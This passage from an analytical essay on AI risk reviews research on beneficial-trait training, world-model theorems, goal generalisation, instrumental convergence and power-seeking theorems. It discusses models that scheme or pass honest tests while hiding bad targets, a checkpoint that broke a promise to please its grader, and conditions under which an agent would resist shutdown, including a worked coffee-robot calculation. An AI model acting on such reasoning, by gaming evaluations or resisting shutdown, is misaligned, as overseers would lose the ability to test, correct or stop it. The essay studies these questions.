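The same pressure may favor patterns that are harder to detect. *Fitness-Seekers* describes influence-seekers, which pursue influence over what the model does after release and will give up reward to get it. Both an influence-seeker and a competent schemer would turn down the offer in an honest test. If developers keep retraining until no model fails the test, they may have removed the problem or only the evidence of it. They could keep some tests out of training, but if every model then fails those tests, developers racing competitors will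 be under pressure to release one anyway.

Scoring each step of a task instead of the final result has a similar weakness. It would reduce the reward for steering toward outcomes, as in the earlier example of a human rating an agent's work hour by hour. But according to Mallen and Shlegeris, schemers would be no less successful in training, since they would do whatever the reviewer rewarded.

### Training on beneficial traits

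If general patterns spread across environments, good patterns should too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and used a language model to generate realistic conversations that would call for them. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit, and a good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

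They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of safety and helpfulness, and its scores improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was statistically significant on 3.

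A second experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. Narrow habits don't easily explain this, because the tasks were so different. In further tests, the model with the full set of traits was harder to push into bad behavior, whether with hostile prompts or with training on unsafe medical answers. The researchers say more work is needed to find out why.

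In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment outside OpenAI. They got similar results with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The effect is therefore real in at least two cases, but developers can't yet rely on it.

These results don't show whether the models gained good targets or got better at recognizing what evaluators reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker could also do well on a safety evaluation. One could apply their method to a model trained on beneficial traits and see whether it stays honest after learning that its grader prefers dishonesty. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of good targets than another high score. Puria (2026) similarly argues in *Puria's Shortform* that developers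 should ask whether a change in training affects a model's actions or its motivations, and should be humble about how well they can predict the effect on motivations.

### Drexler's contrast with evolution

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a misleading comparison with living things. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that evolution and machine learning select for different things. An animal that dies has no more descendants, so evolution made self-preservation basic to everything animals do. Machine learning adjusts a model's internal settings according to how well it performs tasks, and people choose designs and training methods by the same standard. The continued existence of a particular AI system isn't part of the objective.

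Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one. He says that selecting AI systems is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Dairy cows, for example, produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but depend on people to look after them. Learning to win a game doesn't teach a system to seek out more games, a point also made in the online post on chess programs.

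He doesn't deny that AI systems can pursue goals or try to preserve themselves. These tendencies can come from reinforcement learning, human writing or the way people design the systems. But he calls this "contingent agency", because it depends on choices developers can change.

The behavioral selection model supports Drexler's main point. A pattern that writes good code will gain influence whether or not it acts to preserve itself, much as farmers breed productive cows that aren't trying to please them. But a pattern that does act to preserve its influence can score just as well during training, so the reward alone gives no reason to expect training to remove it. Drexler's argument shows that training can work without self-preserving systems, but it doesn't show that training will avoid producing them. The cow comparison is also limited because a cow can't work out what the farmer is looking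 for and act accordingly only while he is watching.

Steering also doesn't require a drive to survive. When the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise, it had no apparent concern for its own future, and the simplest explanation is that completing the task would earn the grader's approval. Drexler might well agree, because his main worry is that AI systems will become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. He mentions social media algorithms, which optimize for engagement and cause addiction and polarization although they have no goals of their own. His contrast with evolution is therefore a better reply to the claim that AI systems will fight to survive than to the claim that they will steer in harmful ways.

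Drexler also argues that people who expect dangerous agents must show that all sufficiently capable AI turns into them, while he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. For instance, he suggests that AI systems could draw up plans and carry out limited tasks while people make the decisions in between. This is a good answer to the claim that danger is inevitable, but to argue that danger is likely, one has to show only that companies are building the dangerous kind of AI, and Højmark and colleagues note that every leading AI company is scaling up reinforcement learning.

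## What does steering reveal about the inside, and about untested conditions?

The argument from steering includes no claim about what happens inside a system. But its second step is a prediction about what the system will do in untested conditions, including when people try to stop it. Past success alone doesn't justify that prediction. Something has to connect the tested conditions with the untested ones, and the obvious candidate is whatever inside the system produced its past success.

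An observer who sees only behavior could try to infer from a system's success what must be inside it, and then use that to predict what it will do next. Researchers have proved that the first step works for one part of what is inside, the system's knowledge of what its actions lead to.

### A theorem about world models

A world model, in this context, is a set of predictions about what will follow from each action in each situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain one, however its developers built or trained it. The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. The proof assumes that:

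- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent has at least two actions, and it never chooses at random.
- For any goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, or any either-or choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

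Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can work out from the agent's choices. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the action is pushing a door, and P is the chance that it opens:

| Chance that the door opens | Sub-goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
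| 30% | 201 | 10% | 4.8 percentage points |
| 30% | 201 | 90% | 14.5 percentage points |
| 30% | 20,001 | 90% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 201 | 10% | 0.3 percentage points |

The third row shows that even an agent with a high failure rate must know its environment well if it can handle very long goals. In the last row, the possible error is over three times the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the door ever opens. The theorem therefore guarantees little about what an agent knows of rare events, which may include attempts to shut it down.

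The observer can get the estimate without looking inside the agent. In the door example, the observer asks the agent to push the door ten times and lets it choose between two ways to succeed. If it first moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it first moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The first move is therefore a bet on how often the door opens. The observer repeats the task with higher values of r until the agent switches from right to left.

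If the door opens on 30 percent of pushes, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38 percent, and the chance of at most three is 65 percent. A perfect agent therefore switches when r reaches 3, which it would do only if the true chance of opening were between about 26 and 36 percent. Ten pushes thus give a rough estimate of that chance, and more pushes give a better one.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

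The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If the left door opens more often than the right one, the agent should push the left door whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect one-step agent's choices don't usefully narrow down what the probabilities could be. This supports part of Soares's argument about long tasks, because success over many steps requires knowledge that success at single steps does not.

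### Agents that gamble or can't see everything

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that placed each bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as a perfect one, yet its bets would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser. For the door in the first row of the table, the largest possible error rises from 4.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

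The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on the goals used in the proof. Those goals have no time limit, so the agent can reach them by wandering at random, and its only real decision is the first bet. They also concern the true states, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. This is why the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the true probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had a time limit.

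*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids some of these problems by testing agents on predictions about their own observations. The agents may choose at random, and they need to do well only on average. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. An agent whose success rate is 3 percent below the best possible rate chooses the wrong side only 4 percent of the time. If the chances were 51 and 49 percent, it could choose the wrong side about three-quarters of the time and still be only 3 percent below the best rate. To succeed, an agent must therefore learn the differences that matter for its tests. When it can't see the full state, its memory must also distinguish pasts that call for clearly different bets.

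Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If none of an agent's tasks involves someone reaching for an off switch, its success doesn't prove that it can predict what the switch does. A language model has probably read about off switches, but the evidence that it understands them comes from its reading, not from the theorem.

### A world model is not a goal

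The agent in these proofs pursues whatever goal someone gives it, so it is retargetable by definition. The theorem shows that the agent knows how its environment works, but not that it has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's behavior contains the information in a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan.

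They compare their result with two older methods. Planning derives behavior from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behavior and a world model. The new theorem derives the world model from behavior and goals, so using it requires knowing the goals, which someone worried about an AI's hidden target doesn't.

An accurate world model gives some reason to expect competence in new situations, because it can help an agent reach almost any goal in the same environment. But Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. Suppose that a machine's temperature and its warning light always change together. An agent could learn to bring about any combination of the two that ever occurs without knowing whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat.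 It would need to know that if someone disconnected the light. People who interfere with an agent often change its environment in this way, for example by cutting off its access to a tool.

The theorem could also be useful for safety. If capable agents must contain accurate world models, developers might be able to extract those models and use them to check the agents' plans, even in domains that people don't understand well. Nobody has yet shown how to do this at the scale of a modern AI system.

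### Block's lookup table

The rest of a system's inner workings are harder to infer from its success at steering. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a simple machine that stores a list, written by programmers, of every sensible conversation someone could type in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand.

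A lookup table could steer outcomes too, without searching, predicting or planning anything. One that listed the best move for every chess position would beat a grandmaster. If a table listed the steps of an attack on a power grid and the response to every countermeasure, its lack of a plan would not make the resulting blackout less harmful.

The difference matters for predicting what happens next. Block's machine and a person would both reply sensibly for an hour, whatever the other party typed, but the machine would have nothing left to type in the second hour. Block answers that people can't talk forever either, and that the programmers could always prepare for a longer test. This is a fair defense of his claim about intelligence, but someone who has watched for 59 minutes still can't predict the next conversation without knowing which of the two is replying.

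He gives another example of misleading success, in which a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but it would get much worse if one of the grandmasters left.

The usual objection to the lookup table is that it would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. The objection succeeds here because predictions about AI only have to cover systems that people can build.

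### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?

If giant tables are impossible in practice, perhaps any system that steers well enough must work somewhat like a planner with a goal. *Agent structure problem*, a short introduction to this idea, traces it to a 2019 post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) tried to make the idea precise enough to prove or disprove. In his working definition, an agent has a world model, a part that plans and a representation of what it values. It uses the world model to predict the results of possible actions, and its values to choose among them.

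Altair's proposal is to filter a large collection of programs:

1. Run every program in many different environments.
2. Keep the ones that reliably bring about good outcomes by some measure.
3. Discard any whose description is longer than a set limit.
4. Check how much agent structure the remaining programs have.

The limit in step 3 rules out the tables, because a table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is a yes or a no, 300 observations require 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A program that works out its responses as it goes can be far shorter. The limit can't be too strict, though, because very short programs can't do much.

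The environments also have to vary. Altair's example is a program that escapes from mazes by always keeping to the left-hand wall. This works in every maze without loops, and the program is tiny, so it would pass a test on such mazes under any reasonable limit on program size. But it has no map, plan or goal. In a maze with loops, it might circle a free-standing block of walls forever.

Altair hoped to show that as the tests get longer and the required performance rises, only programs with agent structure still pass. In 2024 he could not yet state this as a conjecture, because he had no exact definition of structure. He thought it would be just as exciting to find a program that steered robustly without agent structure.

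A real AI model with a trillion internal settings is far too small to hold Block's table, so it must rely on shorter patterns that each cover many cases. These patterns also produce actions in new cases, but they may be more like the left-hand rule, or a large collection of such rules, than like a planner. The model's limited size therefore doesn't guarantee that it will steer toward the same target in new conditions.

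### The same training behavior, different behavior later

Even if researchers proved that good steering requires a planner with a goal, they would not know which goal. Mallen and Shlegeris's fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, for instance, can look the same throughout training. A coding agent might cheat on its tests because it seeks reward in general or because it has a bundle of habits suited to its training tasks, and counting how often it cheats doesn't show which. A more capable version of the reward-seeking agent might find entirely new ways to get reward, such as manipulating the people who score it, while an agent with only those habits is unlikely to try anything so far from what it has practiced.

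In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Its record in training was a reliable guide to how well it would handle new levels, but not to whether it would go for the coin.

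In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of problem systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object, and the other 96 learned to find one and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colors or shapes that the agents had never seen.

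The agents' choices in these new conditions were fairly consistent, even though their training had never required them to choose between objects. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. So the steering carried over to new conditions, but it didn't simply follow the most recent training goal. Agents still favored features of the first object after learning to find the second, and shape usually influenced their choices more than color.

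To explain this, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers for how much an agent values each color and shape. An object's value is roughly the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level.

Suppose that this level is 4, that all values start at 0, and that every feature is equally easy to learn. An agent that first learns to find a black cross will value black at 2 and crosses at 2. If it then learns to find a red cross, the cross already provides half of the required value, so training adds only 1 each to crosses and red. The agent now values crosses at 3, black at 2 and red at 1. Offered a black ring and a red ring, it will tend to choose the black one, although its latest training was on a red object. An agent that had only ever learned to find the red cross would choose the red ring, even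 though both agents would reach the red cross equally reliably in training.

In the full version, some features can be easier to learn than others, and features can affect one another. Its settings were based only on agents that had learned one goal, but it predicted the choices of agents that had learned two better than any alternative the researchers tried. Its treatment of training order may need more work, because a version that ignored order did almost as well. The experiments also used one kind of neural network in one kind of toy maze, and nobody knows whether such a simple account would work for a language model. But the experiments show that training history can help predict an agent's behavior in untested conditions when its latest training performance can't.

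### What "regardless of mechanism" can mean

If two systems would do the same thing in every possible condition, they are equally dangerous, whatever is inside them. Even Block's machine could do as much harm in its hour of conversation as a person who gave the same replies.

But nobody knows everything a system would do. Observers see only a sample of its behavior, and systems with different mechanisms can behave the same way in that sample and differently everywhere else. Defining danger by a system's dispositions doesn't solve this problem, because the untested dispositions are what the observer is trying to predict. So an observer may need to know about the mechanism to forecast harm, even though the harm itself doesn't depend on it.

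People can sometimes make good forecasts without knowing the mechanism. Insurers predict how many drivers will crash without studying any driver's brain, because they have records of millions of similar drivers on similar roads. Brown and Young could forecast in much the same way because they had trained hundreds of similar agents. This approach is much less useful for a new AI model that gets its first real chance to evade human control, because that situation has few close precedents.

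## Does steering by itself lead to gathering resources and resisting shutdown?

People can sometimes predict what a system will do in a situation that has no precedent. For example, anyone can predict that almost all drivers will sometimes stop for fuel, wherever they are going. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison in *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to their book. If nearly every target an AI might have calls for the same few steps, an observer can predict those steps without knowing the target. An instrumental step is one that a system takes because it makes a target easier to reach, such as gaining access, money or time. Many arguments about AI risk rely on the claim that the instrumental steps shared by most targets include gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

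### The same steps for many targets

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Giving a system a harmless goal would therefore not be enough to make it harmless.

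Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they usually do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly all their other goals.

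Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney repeats Russell's line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Bostrom adds that the goal has to extend some way into the future for this to hold. He also points out that the goal only needs something to keep working toward it, so a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

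### The outcome pump

"Reasons" and "drives" still sound like parts of a mind. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the outcome pump, that has no reasons or drives. It contains a small time machine that resets time until a chosen condition holds. If the condition is that a coin lands heads, the user flips the coin once and sees heads, because the pump has erased every history in which it landed tails.

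In the essay, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user sets the pump to increase her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and it resets almost every history in which the user presses it. As the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes the user.

The pump erases histories in which someone presses the button, and in some of the remaining histories the user couldn't press it, even though nothing in the pump opposes the user. An off switch would fail in the same way. Suppose the condition is a full box of paperclips by noon, and on an ordinary morning there is a 50 percent chance that someone switches off the paperclip machine. The box fills 90 percent of the time if the machine stays on, and 1 percent of the time if it doesn't. Someone switched off the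 machine in only about 1 percent of the histories with a full box (0.005 ÷ 0.455).

In most of those histories, though, the person probably just forgot or was busy. The pump has no bias toward violent histories, so it produces violence only when violence is one of the more likely ways for the condition to come true.

A real AI can't reset time, so it has to find actions that work. A 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, connects the two cases. In its main example, someone asks a language model with no goals of its own how to get a lot of paperclips. A strong enough answer might be a program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its replies. The model has only answered a question, but running its answer creates an agent. Veedrac therefore attributes the danger to the strength of the plan. A plan that is very likely to succeed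 has to deal with whatever would stop it, including people, whether or not whatever produced it wants anything.

This explains how searching for plans and judging them only by effectiveness could cause harm. But a plan for buying a hundred paperclips faces few obstacles, and a model could also favor plans that are legal and easy to cancel. To predict whether a model would resist shutdown, one has to know how many targets resistance would help it reach.

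### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered this question for simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of states in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function, which serves as the target, gives each state a number, and the agent always makes the best possible choices for that function.

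They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many targets:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have.
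- The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

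Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favor by swapping rewards between states and counting the results. A simplified Pac-Man game has three final outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The 10 goes to a fruit in four of them and to death in two, so staying alive is best twice as often as dying.

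The general theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. For any given state, most reward functions lead such agents to settle elsewhere if they can. A robot may still pause in the center of a room, because it can leave again. But it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown entirely. The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that counts only its next reward is as likely to enter a room with few options as a room with many.

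*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that agents can tend to seek power without making the best possible choices, which real agents rarely make. If we can rearrange each setting of a decision procedure that leads to death into n settings that lead to survival, without counting any result twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. For a trained system, the setting could be the reward function developers use to train it.

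The theorem also covers a procedure that ignores its setting and chooses at random. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a random player with five possible first moves picks something other than "down" four times out of five. This player "tends" to avoid any given move, but it isn't steering, and it wouldn't look for another route if someone blocked it. The theorem counts settings and doesn't measure how hard a system would try to stay on.

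The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that accepts shutdown whatever its setting, because no rearrangement will make it do anything else. Developers would want an agent to accept shutdown this way while remaining retargetable for everything else.

### A worked example

A small example shows where these results come from. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know its target, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for three quarters of targets.

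If staying on kept n outcomes reachable, the share would be n ÷ (n + 1), which is 91 percent for ten outcomes and 99.9 percent for a thousand. Since a working agent can usually bring about far more than a thousand different outcomes, this looks like a very strong argument that it would avoid shutdown. But the share changes a great deal if we change the assumptions. The following figures are for three outcomes, with values between 0 and 1:

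| Assumption | Share of targets for which staying on is best |
| --- | --- |
| All four values are independent, and the agent can choose freely | 75% |
| The agent stays on but gets one of the three outcomes at random | 50% |
| The agent values the three outcomes equally | 50% |
| Staying on has a cost of 0.25 | 50% |
| Staying on has a cost of 0.5 | 27% |
| Shutdown is 3 times as likely to be the best outcome as each of the others | 50% |
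| Shutdown is 27 times as likely to be the best outcome as each of the others | 10% |
| Shutdown is a tenth as likely to be the best outcome as each of the others | 97% |

Developers shape an agent's targets through training rather than drawing them at random. If they train it on many tasks in which a person interrupts it and it scores well for stopping, shutdown may become far more likely than any other outcome to be the best one. If they reward only finished work, shutdown may become less likely to be best. Having many alternatives to shutdown doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist it. With a thousand alternatives, staying on is best for only half of targets if shutdown is a thousand times as likely to be best as each alternative. One general lesson about accepting shutdown might make it that likely.

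Turner and colleagues point out that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to choose a good one, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner has since argued that training a system on a reward doesn't necessarily make the system pursue it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a cost to AI systems, applies his warning to the theorems.

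It also describes a 2023 attempt by Krakovna and Kramar to bring the theorems closer to real training. They considered only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training, and argued that an agent with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the right set of goals to consider, since an observer can't tell from the training record which of them the agent has. But the probability of avoiding shutdown also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome at all.

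### Counting sheep

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had 1,000 states with independent values, and staying out of it kept only three outcomes reachable, entering Dreamland would be best for 99.7 percent of targets. The counting argument would then imply that engineers could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland.

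A natural reply is that the Dreamland states should be grouped together, because an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in one is much like counting sheep in another. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he notes that it gives up the counting argument. If we group those states, we also have to ask whether the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that matter to the target. If they don't, the share falls from 75 percent to 50. The theorem doesn't specify how to divide the world into outcomes, so it can't supply a realistic probability of resistance. It is still reasonable to think that a working agent can do more for most targets than one that has shut down.

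He also doubts that rearranging values tells us much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. In his view, if a reasonably well-trained AI had decent values, that would not be just luck either.

The example is convincing because we know roughly how people come to have such values. We know much less about how AI systems come to have theirs. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty, for instance, seemed to depend on what it expected its grader to reward. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to conclude, even after imperfect training, that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be right, but it is a prediction about training, and the theorems neither support it nor rule it out.

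Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power from people. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when such agents would disempower others.

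### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Thorstad's bank example showed that an agent may not pursue something useful because it has other concerns. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that the pursuit may not be worth the effort. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to upgrade itself or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

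The possible benefit also shrinks as success becomes more certain. If an agent already has a 99 percent chance of reaching a limited target, extra resources can add at most one percentage point. But Bostrom shows that a limited target doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop gathering resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, if checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. Even a small downside would be enough to stop it. Bostrom also says that agents without easy ways to acquire and use resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

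Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favor either one. This is consistent with the three-quarters result, because the agent in that example gets another choice after deciding to stay on. If it got one of the three outcomes at random instead, staying on would be best for only half of targets.

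Gallow finds that Sia's choices would be biased toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. None of these is a bias toward survival or resources as such. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again between the two. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so random desires would often lead her to play.

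The example is sound but unusual, because few real situations give an agent more choices for risking its own destruction. An agent that has shut down has no choices at all, so when there is an off switch, the bias toward more choices will usually favor staying on. Gallow's other warning, that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely, matters more for forecasts. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. Similarly, random desires could make an agent more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without making extermination likely.

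### When the target matters least

Tarsney tries to save what is true in the thesis while assuming as little as possible about targets. He describes each option by its lotteries, meaning all the sets of probabilities that an agent could give to the possible outcomes if it took that option. He then proves two results about an agent with a random target:

- If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other.
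- If it also extends the other option's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

The second result means that the agent would accept at least a small risk to get the more powerful option. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can come close to extending an agent's range in every direction. The first result also applies to survival, and the second usually does, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing, which should lead to the same outcome as shutting down.

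This assumes that the target doesn't include how the agent treats the people around it. An agent that blocks its off switch when someone presses it, and then does nothing, has still disobeyed, so the result differs from a successful shutdown. If the agent's target includes obedience, that difference could outweigh everything it might gain by staying on.

Tarsney also accepts that one real option rarely contains all the possibilities of another, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Counting the lotteries each option offers doesn't always show which option an agent is more likely to choose. In his example, one path gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A and a 1/3 chance of outcome B. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, and the other with a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. All three lotteries give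 the remaining 1/6 to a third outcome. An agent that prefers A takes the first path, and one that prefers B takes the second, so each path is equally likely. The extra lottery on the second path doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that would have taken that path anyway.

He concludes that instrumental convergence may have limited predictive value in general, but more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could also choose any lottery over outcomes, so an agent with almost any target would favor that position.

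Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this extreme case in *Instrumental Convergence*. They say that a superintelligence would hide copies of itself, build its own factories and remove people's ability to interfere, and that this danger is "relatively insensitive to the details" of what it steers toward. Tarsney's results support this somewhat if the AI has a realistic chance of controlling everything, but very little if it manages a company's database. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an AI with "open-ended preferences" that no amount of resources would satisfy. This is an assumption about what the AI steers toward, and it wouldn't hold for an AI that only had to deliver milk.

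### Four conditions for resisting shutdown

We can now say what has to be true before steering leads a particular system to resist shutdown. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 1 to the system. Resistance then serves the system's targets overall if:

q × (P_on − P_off) > c + w

- q is the chance that resistance works.
- P_on is the chance of reaching the target if the system stays on.
- P_off is the chance that the target comes about anyway if the system shuts down.
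- c is what resisting costs, for example in time or damage.
- w is how much the system's other targets favor accepting the shutdown.

Suppose a coffee robot has a 95 percent chance of fetching the coffee if it stays on and none if it shuts down. Resisting shutdown works half the time and carries a penalty of 0.05. Resisting then raises the chance of coffee by 0.475, so the robot does better by resisting unless w, the weight it gives to obedience, is at least 0.425. If a second robot would have a 90 percent chance of bringing the coffee after the first shuts down, resisting raises the chance by only 0.025. That is less than the penalty, so the first robot does better by not resisting, even if it gives no weight to obedience.

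The system doesn't have to calculate any of this, since habits learned in training could have the same effect. But for resistance to follow from steering toward a target, four conditions have to hold:

1. The off switch lies within the world that the system models. If nothing about the switch affects what the system does, it can't respond to someone reaching for it.
2. Resistance is an available and effective action, so q is well above zero.
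3. The target extends past the shutdown, so P_on is higher than P_off.
4. No competing target favors compliance strongly enough to outweigh the gain.

A system could also resist for some other reason, such as imitating robots in science fiction, but that would need a separate argument.

| System | Switch in its model | Effective resistance | Target extends past shutdown | No competing target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
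| Thermostat | No | No | No, it responds only to the current temperature | Yes |
| Chess program in mid-game | No | No | Yes, checkmate comes later | Yes |
| Long-running AI agent | Usually | Depends on its permissions | Yes, until the task is finished | Depends on its training |

The chess program shows why strong steering isn't enough to make a system resist shutdown. Losing power would end its chance of checkmate, and it has no other target that favors allowing the shutdown, but it would play the same move even if someone were about to unplug it. Making it better at chess wouldn't change this, because its calculations would still cover only the game.

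An AI agent built on a language model, by contrast, has probably been trained on a lot of text about computers and off switches, and it may read in a message when someone plans to shut it down. Whether it resists then depends mainly on what it can do and whether it gives enough weight to compliance. Developers can also work on the third condition, because an agent that steers only toward an hour of work that its reviewer likes has little to gain from preventing a shutdown when the hour ends.

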